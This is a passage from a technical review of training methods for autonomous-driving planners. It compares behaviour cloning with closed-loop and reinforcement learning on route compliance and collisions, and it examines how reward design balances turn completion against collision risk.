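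Here $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the recorded driver's position at that moment, $\kappa_t$ is how far the driver moved in the last step, and $v_t$ and $v_t^*$ are their speeds in metres per second. The run ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road, or travels at more than twice the driver's speed while the driver is moving faster than 1 m/s. In the running example, a car that stays at 40 km/h would get the penalty as soon as the recorded driver slowed below 20 km/h for the turn.

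The researchers trained networks with and without the ego state, which here means speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate. The scores are for closed-loop driving with replayed traffic.

| Network and training | Without ego state | With ego state |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, behaviour cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network, reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

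The ego state lowered the cloned transformer's score by 6.5 points and raised the reinforcement-trained network's score by 11.6. A fairer comparison for the reinforcement-trained network is the small cloned network, which lost only 1.3 points. That loss could be chance, since the preprint doesn't report variation between training runs for these scores. The 11.6-point gain is much clearer, and it suggests that a policy can use its speed well when training exposes it to the results of its own driving. Developers may therefore not have to choose between a policy that copies its motion and one that can't judge its braking.

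The experiment doesn't test route compliance. The reward measures closeness to one recorded drive, and the policy receives only the route that the driver took. Closed-loop training makes the recorded motion less useful after the first few moments, because the policy then produces its own motion. But the lane still indicates the driver's route, and the replayed traffic still responds to the driver's manoeuvre. A policy could earn nearly the full reward by following those cues instead of the route it is given.

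Canevaro and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training makes a policy depend less on such patterns in the traffic. When the other vehicles reacted to the car instead of replaying their paths, the score of the small network trained by cloning fell from 53.64 to 32.36, while the score of the one trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 90.38 to 86.51. This supports their suggestion for traffic. A command-swap test on the same two networks would show whether it also holds for the route.

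### Routes the driver did not take

Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo came closer to answering that question by testing their hierarchical imitation policies on new routes. A route planner produces a series of points along the road, and a learned policy drives along them. The training data came from 10 million ten-second segments of driving in San Francisco.

One study compared behaviour cloning with model-based generative adversarial imitation learning, a closed-loop method. In this method, the policy drives in simulation while a discriminator network learns to distinguish its drives from real ones, and the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. Because the simulator is differentiable, training can use an error late in a drive to directly adjust the actions that led to it. The discriminator also receives the route, so it can learn that real drivers usually stay on theirs and mark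 a missed turn as unrealistic.

The test used 18,593 segments where the route planner had found more than one route. The researchers ran each policy on the driver's route and on a different one, while the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

| Policy | Left the route, driver's route | Left the route, new route | Collided, driver's route | Collided, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no route input | 26.6% | 76.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
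| Cloning | 1.9% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| Closed-loop training | 1.9% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Both kinds of training | 1.9% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The cloned policy left the new route in only 7.8% of segments. The policy without a route input left it in 76.7%, so some of the new routes probably didn't separate from the driver's within ten seconds. Dividing 7.8 by 76.7 gives a failure rate of about 10% in segments where the route mattered, far below the roughly 50% estimated for planners trained on NAVSIM's ordinary data.

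Behaviour cloning therefore doesn't always produce a policy that ignores its route. This policy had far more training data, and it was given a route path instead of a single command. Its route labels were also better, because the planner chose the route before the drivers tried to follow it, so the labels didn't depend on where the car ended up. The drivers left the route in 4.0% of the test segments, so the labels were usually right. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, but all of them would make the route more useful to the network than a command derived by rule from the driver's path.

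Closed-loop training reduced route failures by about two percentage points and more than halved collisions on the new routes. The pattern was similar in 4,406 busier segments where nearby vehicles reacted to the car. The cloned policy left the new route in 9.0% of these segments and collided in 17.2%, compared with 7.0% and 7.3% for the policy with both kinds of training. Closed-loop training thus mainly helped the car drive the new route more safely.

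None of these policies was trained on alternative routes. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that giving a policy the route as an input may not be enough for it to drive reliably on new routes, and suggest further training with explicit constraints or rewards.

### A teacher that can drive to other goals

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also supply the target paths that recordings lack. In the technical report *DriveZero* (September 2026), He, Hu and colleagues at the car maker Xiaomi first trained a teacher, DriveRL, which receives two goal points and exact information about the scene. It learned entirely by driving in simulations based on nuPlan's recordings, without copying human actions. A second network, DriveZero, then learned to reproduce the teacher's paths from camera images.

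The researchers used the teacher to create alternative examples in four steps:

1. They take a recorded scene and change the intended route and its command.
2. They give the teacher a goal on the new route and simulate its drive from the car's recorded starting state.
3. They give the camera planner the original images, the new command and the teacher's path as its target.
4. They score the planner's proposed paths against the new route as well.

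The teacher's path starts from the car's actual speed and position, unlike NavControl's borrowed candidates, so it should continue the car's motion smoothly. This could avoid the loss of comfort seen with TransFuser.

On NAVSIM's ordinary test, planners trained on human paths scored 93.92. Those trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61 with only the recorded goals and 94.41 with alternative goals added, so adding alternative goals doesn't have to make a planner drive worse. But the test uses only the recorded commands, and the published comparison doesn't include a command-swap test, so the 0.80-point improvement may come from more varied driving rather than better compliance.

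The teacher may also ignore some alternative goals. Its training goals were taken from the recorded driver's later route, so they were always consistent with the car's initial motion. Each simulated drive lasted up to 22 seconds, and the teacher's own actions would soon have replaced the driver's motion as a cue. But the camera planner learns from the first four seconds, when the recorded motion matters most. Before using a teacher's path as a target, a developer should check on the map that it takes the commanded road.

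### What the reward has to measure

These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone solves the problem. It increases whatever the reward measures, and many driving rewards credit progress without checking that the policy took the right road.

Suppose a policy ignores its command and follows other cues, which match the recorded driver's manoeuvre at 95% of junctions. Taking the commanded road safely earns a reward of 1, while driving straight past the left turn in the running example earned a PDM score of about 0.83. The table shows how much reward this policy loses on average compared with one that always obeys its command safely.

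| Reward | Only recorded commands | Recorded and alternative commands equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along any road | 0 | 0 |
| PDM score, with progress along the commanded route | 0.008 | 0.083 |
| PDM score, but zero for ending on the wrong road | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If the reward counts progress along any road, the policy gains nothing by turning when commanded, and may do better by going straight at a higher speed. Measuring progress along the commanded route helps, but the policy still loses very little reward by ignoring the command if every training command is the recorded one. Adding alternative commands makes this loss ten times as large, and giving no credit for progress on the wrong road multiplies it by another six.

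The two planners that PlanContext compared before and after reinforcement learning fit this account, since their PDM scores rose but their compliance did not.

A reward of zero for the wrong road creates a different danger. If a collision also earns zero, the policy loses nothing by attempting a turn that will probably end in one. A safe refusal therefore has to earn more than a collision. Let $B$ be the extra reward for completing the turn instead of safely refusing it, $K$ the amount by which a collision is worse than refusing, and $p$ the probability of a collision. Attempting the turn pays only if

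$$(1-p)B>pK,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{B}{B+K}.$$

If $K$ is nine times $B$, the policy gains by attempting any turn with less than a 10% chance of a collision, and a risk close to 10% is far too high for a public road.

*DriveZero* uses a reward of this general form, with penalties for serious events, a single bonus for reaching the goal, and a driving-quality score that totals at most 1 over the whole drive. The balance between the bonus and the penalties determines how much risk the policy takes to reach its goal.

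To make the policy refuse any turn with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the penalty $K$ would have to be about 10,000 times $B$. But most attempts at a turn go badly early in training, so a penalty that large could lead the policy to stop before every junction. It may be more practical to train with a moderate penalty and have a separate safety check reject dangerous paths when the car drives.
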